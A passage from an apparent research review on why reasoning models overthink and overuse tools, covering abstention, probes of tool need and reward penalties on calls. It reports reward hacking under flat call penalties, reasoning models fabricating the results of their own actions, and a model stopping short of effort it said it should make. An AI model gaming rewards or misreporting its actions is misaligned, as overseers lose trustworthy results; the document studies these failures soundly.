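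In 95.5% of its responses, DeepSeek-R1 expressed doubt that the question could be answered. This doubt appeared at about the second step on average, yet the responses averaged 54 steps. Fan and colleagues attribute this to a lack of critical thinking. In a similar result from Zhang and colleagues, models labelled a search tool's results useless but kept calling the tool. But an early doubt isn't a firm conclusion, and a model whose training never rewarded declining to answer has some reason to keep looking for one.

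*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar weakness across 20 sets of questions. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than their underlying ordinary models. The researchers also capped the thinking of one of the two, s1.1, at various lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. More thinking raised its accuracy on questions with answers, but abstention stayed flat on one set and fell on another. Results for o1 were mixed. In the study by Xie and colleagues, more reasoning effort didn't make o4-mini abstain more.

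Kirichenko and colleagues' most useful evidence about causes comes from Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers released a copy after each stage of training. The models got worse at abstaining in the stage that used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. This links the failure to abstain with the reward, though it doesn't show that the same stage caused longer reasoning.

Ignorance seems to explain only part of this. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a similar failure on solvable problems, where a model's activations contain signs that its answer is right but the model doesn't reliably use them to stop. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* finds much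 the same gap between what a model's activations reveal about whether it needs a tool and whether it calls one.

### Thinking instead of acting

Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, use the word differently, to mean relying on internal reasoning when the model should be getting feedback from outside. They gave 19 models real software bugs to fix and had a language model score each run for overthinking from 0 to 10, without telling it whether the fix worked. Runs scored high if the model planned at length without acting, issued several commands without waiting for results, or gave up because it predicted failure. Reasoning models averaged 3.5 and other models 2.2, and models with higher scores fixed fewer bugs.

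Imagining a test's result instead of running the test is nearly the opposite of over-searching. A model with a strong drive for outside information should run the test, so the study counts against such a drive, at least in coding models from early 2025. But the format for issuing commands may have been part of the problem. When o1 could use its built-in system for calling tools, its average overthinking score fell from 2.43 to 1.05 and its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%.

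More reasoning didn't mean more overthinking in this sense. At low reasoning effort, o1 scored 2.77, slightly worse than its 2.43 at high effort. Cuadron and colleagues suggest that extra reasoning may help a model decide when to act, but the difference is small compared with the variation between runs.

### Why the reasoning runs on

The simplest explanation for overthinking is the one already given for tools, that an outcome-only reward does not penalize the extra text. Fan and colleagues similarly hypothesize that weak limits on length during reinforcement learning are to blame.

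They did test whether overthinking can spread by imitation. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a non-reasoning model, to copy 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to unanswerable formulas. It then wrote longer responses to grade-school questions, whether or not a number was missing, and abstained less often. A model can therefore learn to overthink without being rewarded for it.

The training formula may add its own bias. The standard version of group relative policy optimization divides each attempt's effect by its length, which is called length normalization. For example, two wrong attempts at a question might be 200 and 2,000 tokens long, both with an advantage of −1. Each token in the short attempt then gets −0.005, while each token in the long one gets −0.0005. This produces the bias described earlier, towards long answers among the wrong ones and short answers among the right ones.

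Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and tested a correction that stops dividing by length and by the standard deviation of the rewards. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on math problems, once with the standard formula and once with the correction. Responses grew longer as rewards rose in both cases. With the standard formula, they kept growing after the improvement in rewards slowed, while the correction limited this growth and made wrong responses much shorter. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) reports a consistent result from a related training method, which produced longer outputs when it used both right and wrong responses than when it used only right ones. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, still describes the bias as a flaw that trainers need to fix.

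Length normalization explains rambling wrong answers to hard questions well, but it is a poor explanation for 13 right answers to 2 + 3, because it favors brevity when answers are right. It also doesn't explain why Liu and colleagues still saw length grow after their correction. That growth may have occurred simply because longer reasoning solved more problems.

### Thinking and searching compared

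Outcome-only training penalizes neither thinking nor searching. Models do both even when they already have the answer, and they keep doing both on questions that have no answer. Trainers can often cut either with little loss in performance, as Chen and colleagues did with QwQ's tokens and Sun and colleagues did with searches. Too much of either can also lower accuracy.

The differences between overthinking and searching matter more for the question of whether models seek resources. A search can give a model facts that thinking can't, such as who became China's richest person last week. Searching also requires a tool that somebody supplies, and some sources require a login or payment, whereas thinking needs no permission and affects others only through the time and processing power it uses. A model that checks a sum in Roman numerals hasn't faced an access restriction or found someone else's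 password, so its overthinking is almost no evidence of what it would do in those situations.

Overthinking on easy problems is some evidence about why models over-search. If the cause is the lack of a penalty for extra steps, models should overthink as well as over-search, whereas a special drive for outside information would explain only the over-searching. Suppose someone treats these as rival explanations and considers them equally likely. They put the chance of overthinking at 90% if the cause is the missing penalty and 50% if it is the special drive, since models might overthink for unrelated reasons. Seeing that models do overthink should raise their confidence in the missing penalty from 50% to about 64%. The numbers are invented, but a modest shift like this seems right.

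An instrumental explanation that includes thinking fits the parallel better. Good's theorem concerns an agent that already knows everything its evidence implies, and real models don't. A model that works out 17 × 24 learns something new from information it already had, and checking the result may catch a mistake. Thinking can therefore be a way of gathering information, with the same rule for stopping. Bostrom's agent that endlessly recounts its paperclips would presumably recheck its arithmetic too. This explanation predicts both excess thinking and excess tool use, so finding both doesn't count against it. Habit also predicts both, if a model has learned to continue whenever it could stop.

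No published study seems to have measured overthinking and excessive searching in the same models on matched questions. Results from separate studies suggest that the two don't always occur together. GPT-OSS-120B used few thinking tokens on the easy questions in *OptimalThinkingBench*, but in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* it ran more than twice as many searches as the most accurate agent. The tasks were very different, so this is only weak evidence.

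A better test would penalize thinking but not searching. If the model also searched less, that would suggest a general habit of continuing to work. If it searched more, it would be replacing a penalized way of reducing uncertainty with an unpenalized one, as an agent weighing its options should.

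## Whether the extra calls serve a purpose

A search serves a purpose if the model makes it because it still lacks information it needs. To test this, an experimenter can change how useful a call is and see whether the model adjusts its calls accordingly. Adams and Dickinson ran this kind of test on rats by making food pellets worthless to them. Several teams have run rough versions on language models by making tasks easier, telling models that calls were expensive, or measuring how well a model could do without its tool.

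### Easy tasks and expensive tools

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* introduces When2Tool, a benchmark with 18 kinds of task. A third of them require calculation, a third require recalling a fact, and a third require following a procedure, such as tracing a program. Each kind has three difficulty levels. Easy tasks include 20 + 20, the capital of France and the output of a one-line program. Hard tasks include multiplying numbers in the trillions, stating facts about invented entities, and tracing a program through 20 rounds of a loop. Without tools, the six models tested (four Qwen3 and two Llama) solved 69.4% of the easy tasks and 15.5% of the hard ones.

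The main results cover 2,250 tasks of 15 kinds, leaving out three kinds that need a chain of calls. With a neutral prompt, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls on the 750 easy tasks, but it could solve only about 37% of them without tools, so it may have needed most of those calls. Llama-3.3-70B provides stronger evidence of overuse, because it could solve about 75% of the easy tasks alone yet made 1,482 calls on them, or roughly two per task.

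The researchers then varied the prompt to make tool use mandatory, allow it only if necessary, describe tools as expensive, or forbid them. The table shows how three of these prompts changed the results, averaged over the six models. With the neutral prompt, the models averaged about 1.3 calls per task.

| Prompt | Calls per easy task | Calls per hard task | Accuracy, easy | Accuracy, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
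| Only if necessary | −0.09 | −0.04 | −0.3 points | −1.9 points |
| Expensive, use sparingly | −0.55 | −0.35 | −6.3 points | −11.1 points |
| Do not use any tools | −0.72 | −0.69 | −18.1 points | −41.4 points |

Telling the models to call tools only if necessary changed almost nothing. Perhaps they already treated their calls as necessary, or perhaps they didn't assess necessity at all. Telling them the tools were expensive cut about a third of all calls. The models cut more on easy tasks, but they also dropped many calls they needed. A model that weighed each call would have dropped calls on easy tasks and kept nearly all of those on hard ones.

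The paper's measure is the accuracy lost per call saved. For every 100 calls that Qwen3-4B saved on hard tasks, it got about 42 more answers wrong, compared with 17 on easy tasks. But calls on hard tasks matter more by design, so any model that dropped some of them would show a gap like this. The number of calls dropped on hard tasks is better evidence that the models chose badly.

The results also differ widely between models, which the average doesn't show. Qwen3-32B made 0.38 fewer calls per easy task, 0.20 fewer per medium task and only about 0.08 fewer per hard task, and its accuracy fell by less than a point. This fits the instrumental explanation, since the model dropped its least useful calls first. Qwen3-4B made 77% fewer calls overall and lost 18.5 points. Qwen3-14B lost 16.3 points, so the ability to choose calls well doesn't simply grow with size.

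Under the outright ban, the models still averaged about 0.6 calls per task. The ban cut calls by about the same amount at every difficulty level, which looks more like partial obedience than weighing the need for each call.

### The same prompts on search questions

An appendix repeats the experiment with Qwen3-4B and a search engine. The table gives the number of searches the model made on 250 questions from each set, with its accuracy in brackets.

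| Questions | Neutral prompt | Tool use mandatory | Tools expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 263 (44.8%) | 252 (44.8%) | 353 (42.0%) |
| TriviaQA | 344 (69.6%) | 289 (68.8%) | 347 (65.6%) |
| HotpotQA | 802 (26.0%) | 367 (26.0%) | 452 (24.8%) |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 670 (36.4%) | 312 (36.0%) | 477 (34.8%) |
| MuSiQue | 829 (19.6%) | 362 (20.4%) | 415 (12.8%) |

On the last three sets, telling the model that it had to use the tool cut its searches by more than half, with no clear change in accuracy. So at least half of the searches it made under the neutral prompt didn't measurably improve its accuracy. It's hard to see why a model that weighed the value of each search would search less when told to search. Perhaps the model treated one or two searches as enough to comply with the instruction.

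Describing search as expensive also reduced searches on those three sets, but increased them by a third on Natural Questions. These results come from one small model, and differences of a few points in accuracy could be due to chance. Still, the results suggest that the number of calls depends at least as much on how the model interprets its instructions as on what information it needs.

### A signal of need inside the model

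The researchers next looked in the models' activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text, for signs that the model needed tools. They recorded whether each model could solve each task without tools. They then used 900 tasks to train a probe, a simple classifier, to predict this from the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They tested the probe on the other 2,250 tasks.

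The probes had AUROCs (areas under the receiver operating characteristic curve) between 0.89 and 0.96 on the six models. The AUROC is the chance that a probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen task that needed the tool than to a randomly chosen task that didn't. Guessing would get 0.5, and a perfect probe would get 1.

The researchers used the probe to control the models. When the probe predicts that a model can solve a task without a tool, a program begins the model's response with "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise, the program writes that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the response and can still do the opposite. On average, this method cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. Unlike the prompt about expense, it mostly removed calls on easy tasks, 0.66 per easy task and 0.24 per hard one. Qwen3-4B made 809 fewer calls and got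 only about 16 more answers wrong, or roughly one more wrong answer for every 50 calls dropped.

Results again varied widely among models. Llama-3.1-8B lost 9.8 points, while Llama-3.3-70B gained 5.2. That gain is weak evidence about the probe, because what the added sentence said had little effect on Llama-3.3-70B. When the researchers varied how readily the probe recommended a tool, the model made between 2,804 and 2,976 calls at every setting, down from 4,377 with no added sentence. Starting the model's response for it seems to have removed a third of its calls and improved its answers, which suggests that many of the removed calls served no purpose.

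On tasks that need a chain of calls, the sentence sometimes had the opposite effect. It led Llama-3.3-70B to make 82% more calls, and accuracy rose from 62.4% to 80.3%. Qwen3-1.7B, however, did better with fewer calls. With the neutral prompt, it made 1,180 calls on 450 of these tasks and got 21.2% right. When steered away from nearly all calls, it made 85 and got 59.2% right. A model that aimed for correct answers and could recognize how badly it used the tools would have avoided them.

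### Whether the models "already know"

The paper concludes that models already know when they need a tool but fail to act on it. This means both that the activations contain information about need and that this information amounts to something the model knows. There is good evidence for the first claim, but the probe may be detecting something simpler than need.

A probe could score well on When2Tool by recognizing surface features of hard tasks, which often contain twelve-digit numbers, invented names or long programs, without detecting anything about the model's abilities. The probe's scores of between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level don't rule this out, because every level mixes different kinds of task. The easy level, for example, includes both 20 + 20 and the MD5 hash (a string of 32 characters computed from a text) of "hello", so a probe that associated hashes with failure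 would score well there too.

The researchers tested whether the original probe captures more than task difficulty by training a second probe only to tell easy tasks from hard ones. When they used the second probe to control Qwen3-4B, one setting gave 82.2% accuracy with 0.469 calls per task, compared with 84.8% and 0.456 for the original probe. So the original probe captures something beyond the difficulty label, but perhaps not much. The researchers say the comparison doesn't show that the signal is independent of surface cues.

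The signal is weaker on real search questions, where a hard question can look just like an easy one. The AUROC for Qwen3-4B ranged from 0.64 to 0.84 across six sets. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* found the same contrast between arithmetic and factual questions and also suggests that the length of an arithmetic expression indicates its difficulty.

The second part of the claim is harder to support, because a model need not use everything that a probe can find, just as a doctor may hear signs of an illness in a patient's voice without the patient knowing about it. Some evidence comes from *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity*, in which researchers trained one probe to predict whether the model needed a tool and another to predict whether it would call one. Each probe corresponds to a direction in activation space. In the late layers, just before the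 model wrote its first word, the two directions were nearly at right angles, so pushing the activations along one would barely move them along the other.

The paper interprets this as a gap between knowing and doing. It compares the measured need for each question with the need probe's prediction, and that prediction with the model's action. Most mismatches arise between the prediction and the action, even when the probe is confident. But the researchers trained the probe to predict measured need, so an accurate probe will mostly match it whatever the model believes. The results fit equally well with a model that has no view about need, but whose activations happen to reflect how hard the question is.

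The need probe is useful to engineers whether or not the extra calls serve a purpose. When the researchers used it to force or block calls, the share of questions on which Qwen3-8B's action didn't match its need fell from 41.6% to 9.4% for arithmetic questions and from 30.5% to 19.9% for factual ones.

### Calls and measured knowledge

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* concludes nearly the opposite, that models misjudge what they know. Its main evidence is the experiment with 1,024 attempts at each grade-school or AIME problem, where models called a Python interpreter no less often on problems they could reliably solve without it.

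The mismatch also appeared on hard problems. Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Pro often made no calls on problems they solved less than 20% of the time. The paper suggests that the models wrongly believed they had found the answer.

The exact counts are less reliable than the overall pattern because they evidently depend a great deal on the setup. In the paper's first experiment, Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls on grade-school problems it could solve alone, compared with 2.2 on the easiest problems in this experiment.

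The researchers then tried to correct the misjudgment by direct preference optimization, a training method that shows a model pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For each grade-school problem, they paired a correct response that made at most one call with a response that made many. Training cut calls by 22.7% in Qwen3-8B and 82.8% in ReTool-32B. About 96% of the problems behind these figures are grade-school ones, so the figures are weak evidence about harder problems. The table shows calls per problem on each set, with accuracy in brackets.

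| Model | Grade-school problems | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.2 (86%) | 1.9 (43%) | 1.2 (27%) |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 1.6 (90%) | 1.4 (33%) | 1.5 (33%) |
| ReTool-32B | 2.5 (87%) | 3.1 (50%) | 3.1 (37%) |
| ReTool-32B, trained | 0.5 (94%) | 1.2 (53%) | 2.5 (43%) |

After training, ReTool-32B called the tool much less often on grade-school problems than on competition problems, whereas before training it had called it almost equally often on both. It may have learned to rely on its own knowledge, or it may just as easily have learned not to call tools on short word problems about everyday situations, the only kind it was trained on. Qwen3-8B changed less consistently. Its ten-point drop on one of the AIME sets amounts to three problems, because each set has only 30.

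### Ignorance or inaction

The two papers give conflicting accounts of where the decision to call a tool goes wrong. If a model doesn't register what it knows, a probe should find little information about whether a call is needed. If the model has that information but ignores it, correcting its beliefs about what it knows shouldn't help.

The disagreement may come partly from the tasks. Differences in difficulty are obvious in When2Tool, but most grade-school word problems look alike. A model could detect that a trillion-scale multiplication is too hard for it and still be unable to predict which of two word problems it will get wrong.

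Two other results in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* count against ignorance as the main cause. The researchers compared ways of deciding which tasks Qwen3-4B should do without a tool, choosing settings that left about 0.76 calls per task. Accuracy was 85.6% when they used the model's likelihood of beginning its response with a tool call, 87.1% when they used its answer to whether it could solve the task alone, and 90.4% when they used the probe. So the model's stated judgment of its own ability was a slightly better guide than its inclination to call, which would be odd if it called only because it judged itself unable.

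The researchers also fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 6,000 examples that showed a direct answer where the model had succeeded alone and a tool call where it had failed. These examples should have taught the model what it does and doesn't know, but calls rose slightly, from 0.94 to 1.00 per task. The preference pairs in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* favored fewer calls, and training on them reduced calls. The preference training may therefore have worked by discouraging calls rather than by correcting the models' beliefs about what they know, though the comparison is only suggestive because the models, tasks and methods all differed.

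Three experiments would help settle whether the extra calls serve a purpose. The simplest is to tell the model, truthfully, that it solved a problem in 98 of 100 attempts without the tool. If the calls result from low confidence in its answers, they should then stop, but if they are habitual, they should continue. A control group could receive an equally long statement about a different problem.

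The second test is to train a probe on the grade-school problems alone to predict the success rates from the 1,024 attempts. If it does no better than a probe given only the length and wording of each problem, the models probably don't represent how likely they are to solve a problem.

The third would show whether a model uses the signal. An experimenter could push the model's activations along the need direction, or erase that direction, and count the calls. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity* reports that steering activations can flip a model's decision to call. If changing the need direction left the calls unchanged, the model wouldn't be using the signal to decide, and it would be misleading to say that it knows whether it needs a call.

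### Models that gather too little

Researchers have also tried to measure directly how far a model works towards a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They calculate

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) ÷ (best score within its abilities − random score)

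If random choices would build a 15 cm tower and full use of a model's abilities would build a 19 cm one, a model that builds a 17 cm tower has a goal-directedness of 0.5, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 4 cm improvement. Measuring the result against what the model could have done separates a failure to use its abilities from a lack of ability.

One of their tasks directly tests information gathering. The model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. It can measure each block any number of times without penalty, but each measurement has a typical error of 10%. The prompt says that repeating a measurement improves the estimate. Suppose one block is 10 cm tall and another is 10.5 cm. Measuring each once will put them in the right order only about 64% of the time, while averaging nine measurements of each raises this to about 86%.

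To find out what the models were capable of, Everitt and colleagues also asked them just to estimate a block's height. All eight models took fewer measurements per block when they needed the heights to build something. Some reduction makes sense, because a builder needs to know only which blocks are tallest, not their exact heights. But most models chose worse blocks than they could have. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure more, and went ahead without doing so. When the researchers told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", its towers improved but still fell short of what it could have built.

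The models stopped gathering information too soon, the reverse of over-searching, even though the information was useful and they could gather it without penalty. They therefore had no strong general drive to gather it. They may have been following other aims from their training, such as keeping responses short. The researchers left out runs that went on too long, usually past about 100 steps, which would have removed some cases of endless measuring. They point out that a model can get stuck repeating itself, so a high count of measurements doesn't distinguish deliberate behavior from habit. They ran these tests in March and April 2025, on models that are now old. They also tried reasoning models, but these were hard to evaluate because they often made up the results of their own actions.

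*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioral tests with probes. It found that an agent handled tasks involving instrumental goals well, but that goal-like cues could affect its behavior even when they were irrelevant to the task. A tool that can't help with the question might act as such a cue.

### How the explanations fare

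The best test of whether extra calls serve a purpose would give the model the answer before offering it the tool. Redundant searches are a natural version of this test, since the model already has the answer when it makes them. In the models that Sun and colleagues examined, the last search was redundant on at most 32% of questions. A model that searched regardless of what it had found would have made redundant searches far more often. When a model stops searching therefore depends partly on what it has found, even in models that nearly always make a first search.

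The table sets the main results against the explanations for over-searching.

| Result | Fits | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B gives up easy calls first when told that tools are expensive | Instrumental goal | Habit |
| Making search mandatory halves searches without lowering accuracy | Habit tied to the wording of the prompt | Instrumental goal |
| Calls stay level as the success rate without tools rises | Habit, misjudged knowledge | Instrumental goal, if the model judges its knowledge well |
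| A model's stated ability guides calls better than its inclination to call | Habit | Misjudged knowledge as the only cause |
| Models measure too little when measuring is free | Other aims, such as brevity | Information wanted for itself |
| Models usually stop once they have the answer | Instrumental goal, misjudged knowledge | Habit, for later searches |

Most of these results are compatible with training that had no penalty for extra calls, because the missing penalty explains only why training didn't remove the calls, not what causes each one.

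Habit best explains the first call, at least in the smaller open models that most of this evidence comes from. Whether a model makes another call seems to depend more on what it has found so far. Without any retraining, Qwen3-32B also chose sensibly which calls to skip when its prompt included a reason to skip some. A similar test on current frontier models, with a stated number of points deducted for each call, would show whether they choose at least as well.

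## What happens when training puts a price on calls

When told that tools are expensive, most models gave up useful calls along with useless ones. Training can discourage calls more forcefully, by subtracting a penalty for them from the reward on thousands of questions. This tests what causes useless calls. If models make them because calls carry no penalty, adding one should remove them and leave the useful ones. Researchers have tried several kinds of penalty. Most cut calls by half or more, but some also taught models to stop looking for information they needed.

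### A flat charge

The simplest design charges the same amount for every call:

reward = 1 if the answer is right (0 if wrong) − c × number of calls

When Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty on searches, accuracy fell below that of outcome-only training, searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed near step 250. They call this reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way the trainers didn't intend. The penalty lets a model raise its reward by not searching, as well as by finding answers.

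This is surprising at first. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty c is 0.05 per call, a search that raises the chance of a right answer from 20% to 70% adds 0.5 to the expected reward. That is ten times the penalty, so a model that weighed each search would keep making it.

If a flat penalty per search also applies to wrong answers, training on questions the model can't yet answer teaches it not to search, even though many of those questions need a search. Suppose a model fails a hard question in all eight attempts, and four of those attempts made two searches each. If the reward depends only on the outcome, every advantage is zero. With a penalty of 0.05 per search, the attempts that searched score −0.1 and the others score 0. The training algorithm then subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of −1 and +1. A penalty of 0.001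 would give the same advantages.

### Charging only for right answers

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* avoids this problem by charging only for calls that lead to a right answer. Its balanced reward is

- right answer: 1 − 0.05 × number of calls, counting at most 16 calls
- wrong answer: −1

A right answer after 16 calls scores 1 − 0.8 = 0.2, well above the −1 for a wrong answer. If every attempt fails, they all score −1, so the model doesn't learn to give up.

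In the earlier example, a model is right 90% of the time from memory and 95% of the time after a search. Under this reward, its expected score is 0.80 from memory and about 0.85 with one search, so it should search. If the first search finds nothing, a second is barely worthwhile (0.850 against 0.847), and a third isn't worthwhile.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* applied the balanced reward to models that had already been through outcome-only training with a Python interpreter.

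| Model and problems | Calls before | Calls after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, grade-school | 2.2 | 0.3 | 92.3% | 92.4% |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 4.5 | 2.3 | 40.0% | 35.8% |
| 7B, AIME 2025 | 8.6 | 2.5 | 23.3% | 24.2% |
| 32B, grade-school | 0.5 | 0.1 | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| 32B, AIME 2024 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 56.9% | 59.2% |
| 32B, AIME 2025 | 4.1 | 1.7 | 54.7% | 53.3% |

The paper reports that calls fell by 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model, though the figures in its table imply about 58% for the 32B model. The largest loss of accuracy, on AIME 2024, was 10 of 240 attempts and could be due to chance. Calls fell by at least 80% on the grade-school problems and by 49% to 71% on the competition problems, so the models mostly gave up calls where they needed them least. This is close to what we would expect if the models had kept making those calls because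 training did not penalize them.

Calls can fall even without an explicit penalty, so a comparison with outcome-only training is essential. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), a model that uses tools on images went from 0.63 calls per question to about 0.1 during reinforcement learning, under a penalty that the paper describes as implicit. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* did compare training under its two rewards, and the balanced reward led to far fewer calls.

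An appendix to the same paper is harder to reconcile with this. It varies the number of attempts per question and the randomness of the model's word choices during training with the balanced reward. With 32 attempts, the number used in the main experiment, the 7B model still averaged 4.7 calls, hardly fewer than the 5.1 it made after outcome-only training. Either the reward's effect depends heavily on the randomness setting or the runs differed in some other way.

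### Comparing attempts with the fewest calls that worked

A fixed price treats a question that needs four searches like one that needs none. Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *OTC*, instead compare each attempt with an estimate of the fewest calls the question needs. The estimate, n, is the smallest number of calls in any right attempt so far. A wrong answer scores 0. A right answer after m calls scores

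sin(π × m ÷ (m + n))

or, if n is zero,

cos(π × m ÷ (2m + c))

where c is the limit on calls, which was 4 in their search experiments. The formulas give these scores for a right answer.

| Calls made | Fewest so far: 0 | Fewest so far: 1 | Fewest so far: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | | |
| 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.87 |

The reward multiplies the efficiency score by the correctness score, so a wrong answer scores zero however few calls the model makes. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead, the model learned to increase its reward by making fewer calls without getting the answer right, similar to the failure under a flat penalty on calls.

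Even with multiplication, the penalty is large. In the 90% and 95% example, n will soon be zero, because the model is often right from memory. A search then gives an expected score of 0.95 × 0.87, or about 0.82, compared with 0.90 from memory, so the model scores higher on average by skipping a search that would halve its errors. The estimate n can also be too low. Because n never rises, a single lucky guess sets it to zero for the rest of training, and the model loses reward for searches it needs.

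The results fit this concern. On HotpotQA, a 7B model averaged 3.74 searches per question under Jin and colleagues' method and 1.01 under Wang and colleagues' method, while its accuracy fell only from 38.0% to 36.6%. On Bamboogle, a set of multi-step questions absent from its training, searches fell from 3.64 to 0.78 and accuracy fell from 37.5% to 25.0%. Some of the reduction may come from Wang and colleagues' prompt, which told the model to call tools only when necessary.

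They also trained a version with proximal policy optimization, scoring every right answer as if n were zero. In principle this is harsher on hard questions, but the 7B model still made 1.83 searches per question on Bamboogle and got 39.1% right. The training algorithm seems to matter as much as the penalty for calls, perhaps because group relative policy optimization magnifies small differences between attempts.

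Other teams have also had trouble with this reward. *AdaTIR* (2026) reports a 14.2% drop in accuracy in one comparison, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model limited to one call. When *CARE-PO* used the reward to train a 27-billion-parameter model, calls fell to 0.01 per attempt after step 300, though smaller models didn't collapse.

*CARE-PO* reduces the risk of collapse by adding a recorded successful attempt, complete with its tool calls, to each group. It also fixes a budget for each question before training, so the standard doesn't tighten as the model makes fewer calls. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) also uses a budget, based on the number of calls in a reference solution plus some slack. The penalty is zero up to the budget B and α × (calls − B) ÷ B above it, where α sets the penalty's strength.

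### Grading each search

Some researchers grade searches individually instead of penalizing the total number. According to Sun and colleagues, Search Wisely rewards searches that the model makes with high confidence, and HiPRAG has another language model judge whether each search was necessary. Rewarding confidence should reduce over-searching only if the model's confidence reflects whether it needs the search, and a model can be confident in a query without needing the result.

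Sun and colleagues instead make the model give a provisional answer after each search. Let t be the number of searches before the first right provisional answer. The rewards for efficiency are then roughly

- 0.4 ÷ t − 0.05 for each search up to that point
- −0.1 for each later search
- 0.025 for each search if the model never finds the answer

If the first search is enough, the model earns 0.35 by stopping there and 0.25 if it searches once more. If it needs two searches, it earns 0.15 for each, or 0.30 in total. These amounts are added to the rewards for a right final answer and for searches that improve the provisional answer. Failed attempts earn slightly more if they include more searches, whereas under a flat penalty per search they would earn less. This preserves the incentive to search on hard questions, but on an unanswerable question it would reward the model for searching until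 it reached the limit.

With this reward, a 7B model averaged 1.27 searches and 48.0% accuracy, compared with 2.36 searches and 46.8% for a model trained by Jin and colleagues' method. The model trained with this reward still averaged slightly more than one search per question on each of the three single-fact sets, including questions it could presumably have answered from memory. Because the first provisional answer comes after the first search, the reward removes redundant later searches but still credits the first one even if the model already knew the answer.

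### Comparing attempts with and without search

Tang and colleagues penalize both kinds of waste. The penalty depends on how well the model does in four attempts without search and four with search available.

- If at least two attempts without search are right, the question needs no search, and each search loses 0.05.
- If no attempt without search is right but at least one with search is, only searches beyond the fewest in any right attempt lose 0.05 each.
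- Otherwise, searches are free.

The charge applies only to fully correct answers, and the algorithm calculates advantages separately for the two sets of four.

Suppose a model fails all four attempts to answer the question about the singer behind the fragrance "Curious" without search. With search, three attempts succeed, after two, three and five searches, and a fourth stops after one search and answers incorrectly. The minimum number of searches in a successful attempt is two.

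| Searches | Answer | Charge | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Right | 0 | 1.00 | +0.74 |
| 3 | Right | 0.05 | 0.95 | +0.61 |
| 5 | Right | 0.15 | 0.85 | +0.37 |
| 1 | Wrong | 0 | 0 | −1.72 |

Training still reinforces all three successful attempts, including the one with three redundant searches, and strongly discourages giving up early. If the fourth attempt had also succeeded after two searches, the advantages would be +0.82 for each attempt with two searches, 0 for the one with three and −1.63 for the one with five. The reward therefore trains the model to find the answer first, and to use fewer searches once it can find the answer reliably.

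Suppose the model eventually remembers the singer's birthplace and succeeds in two attempts without search. Each search then reduces the reward by 0.05. But the algorithm doesn't compare these attempts with the ones where search is available, so the model learns to skip searching altogether only if one of the attempts with search available happens to skip it.

Tang and colleagues also delay the penalty for calls, rewarding only correctness until performance stops improving. The table shows average searches per question on seven test sets, with accuracy in brackets.

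| Model | Outcome-only reward | With the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.26 (46.5%) | 1.13 (45.8%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.94 (50.2%) | 0.97 (48.7%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.21 (53.6%) | 1.25 (52.8%) |

For the 3B model, applying the penalty from the start of training cut searches only a little further, to 0.95, but lowered accuracy to 40.9%. The timing of the penalty can therefore matter as much as its size. A model that hasn't yet learned to search well gains less from searching, so a penalty more easily trains it not to search.

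At 7B, HiPRAG averaged 2.19 searches with 49.8% accuracy. Tang and colleagues' model made fewer than half as many searches and was about one point less accurate. In their tests, HiPRAG also searched on every question that the model could have answered from memory. This comparison needs caution because the 3B version of HiPRAG got 68.8% of TriviaQA questions right in their tests but at most 23.4% in tests by Sun and colleagues. The two teams scored answers differently, but the gap was much smaller for other methods, so at least one of the HiPRAG runs probably had a fault.

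### Which calls disappeared

Tang and colleagues' penalty on search calls removed many useless searches. The 7B model had searched on every question it could answer without searching, and afterwards it searched on 45.9% of them. The redundant share of its searches fell from 15.4% to 6.3%.

The training also removed some useful searches. The 7B model's accuracy stayed within a point of its earlier level on the three single-fact sets, but fell from 57.6% to 53.6% on HotpotQA, where the model now averaged only 0.96 searches. Accuracy fell by about three points on two of the other three multi-step sets and rose slightly on the third.

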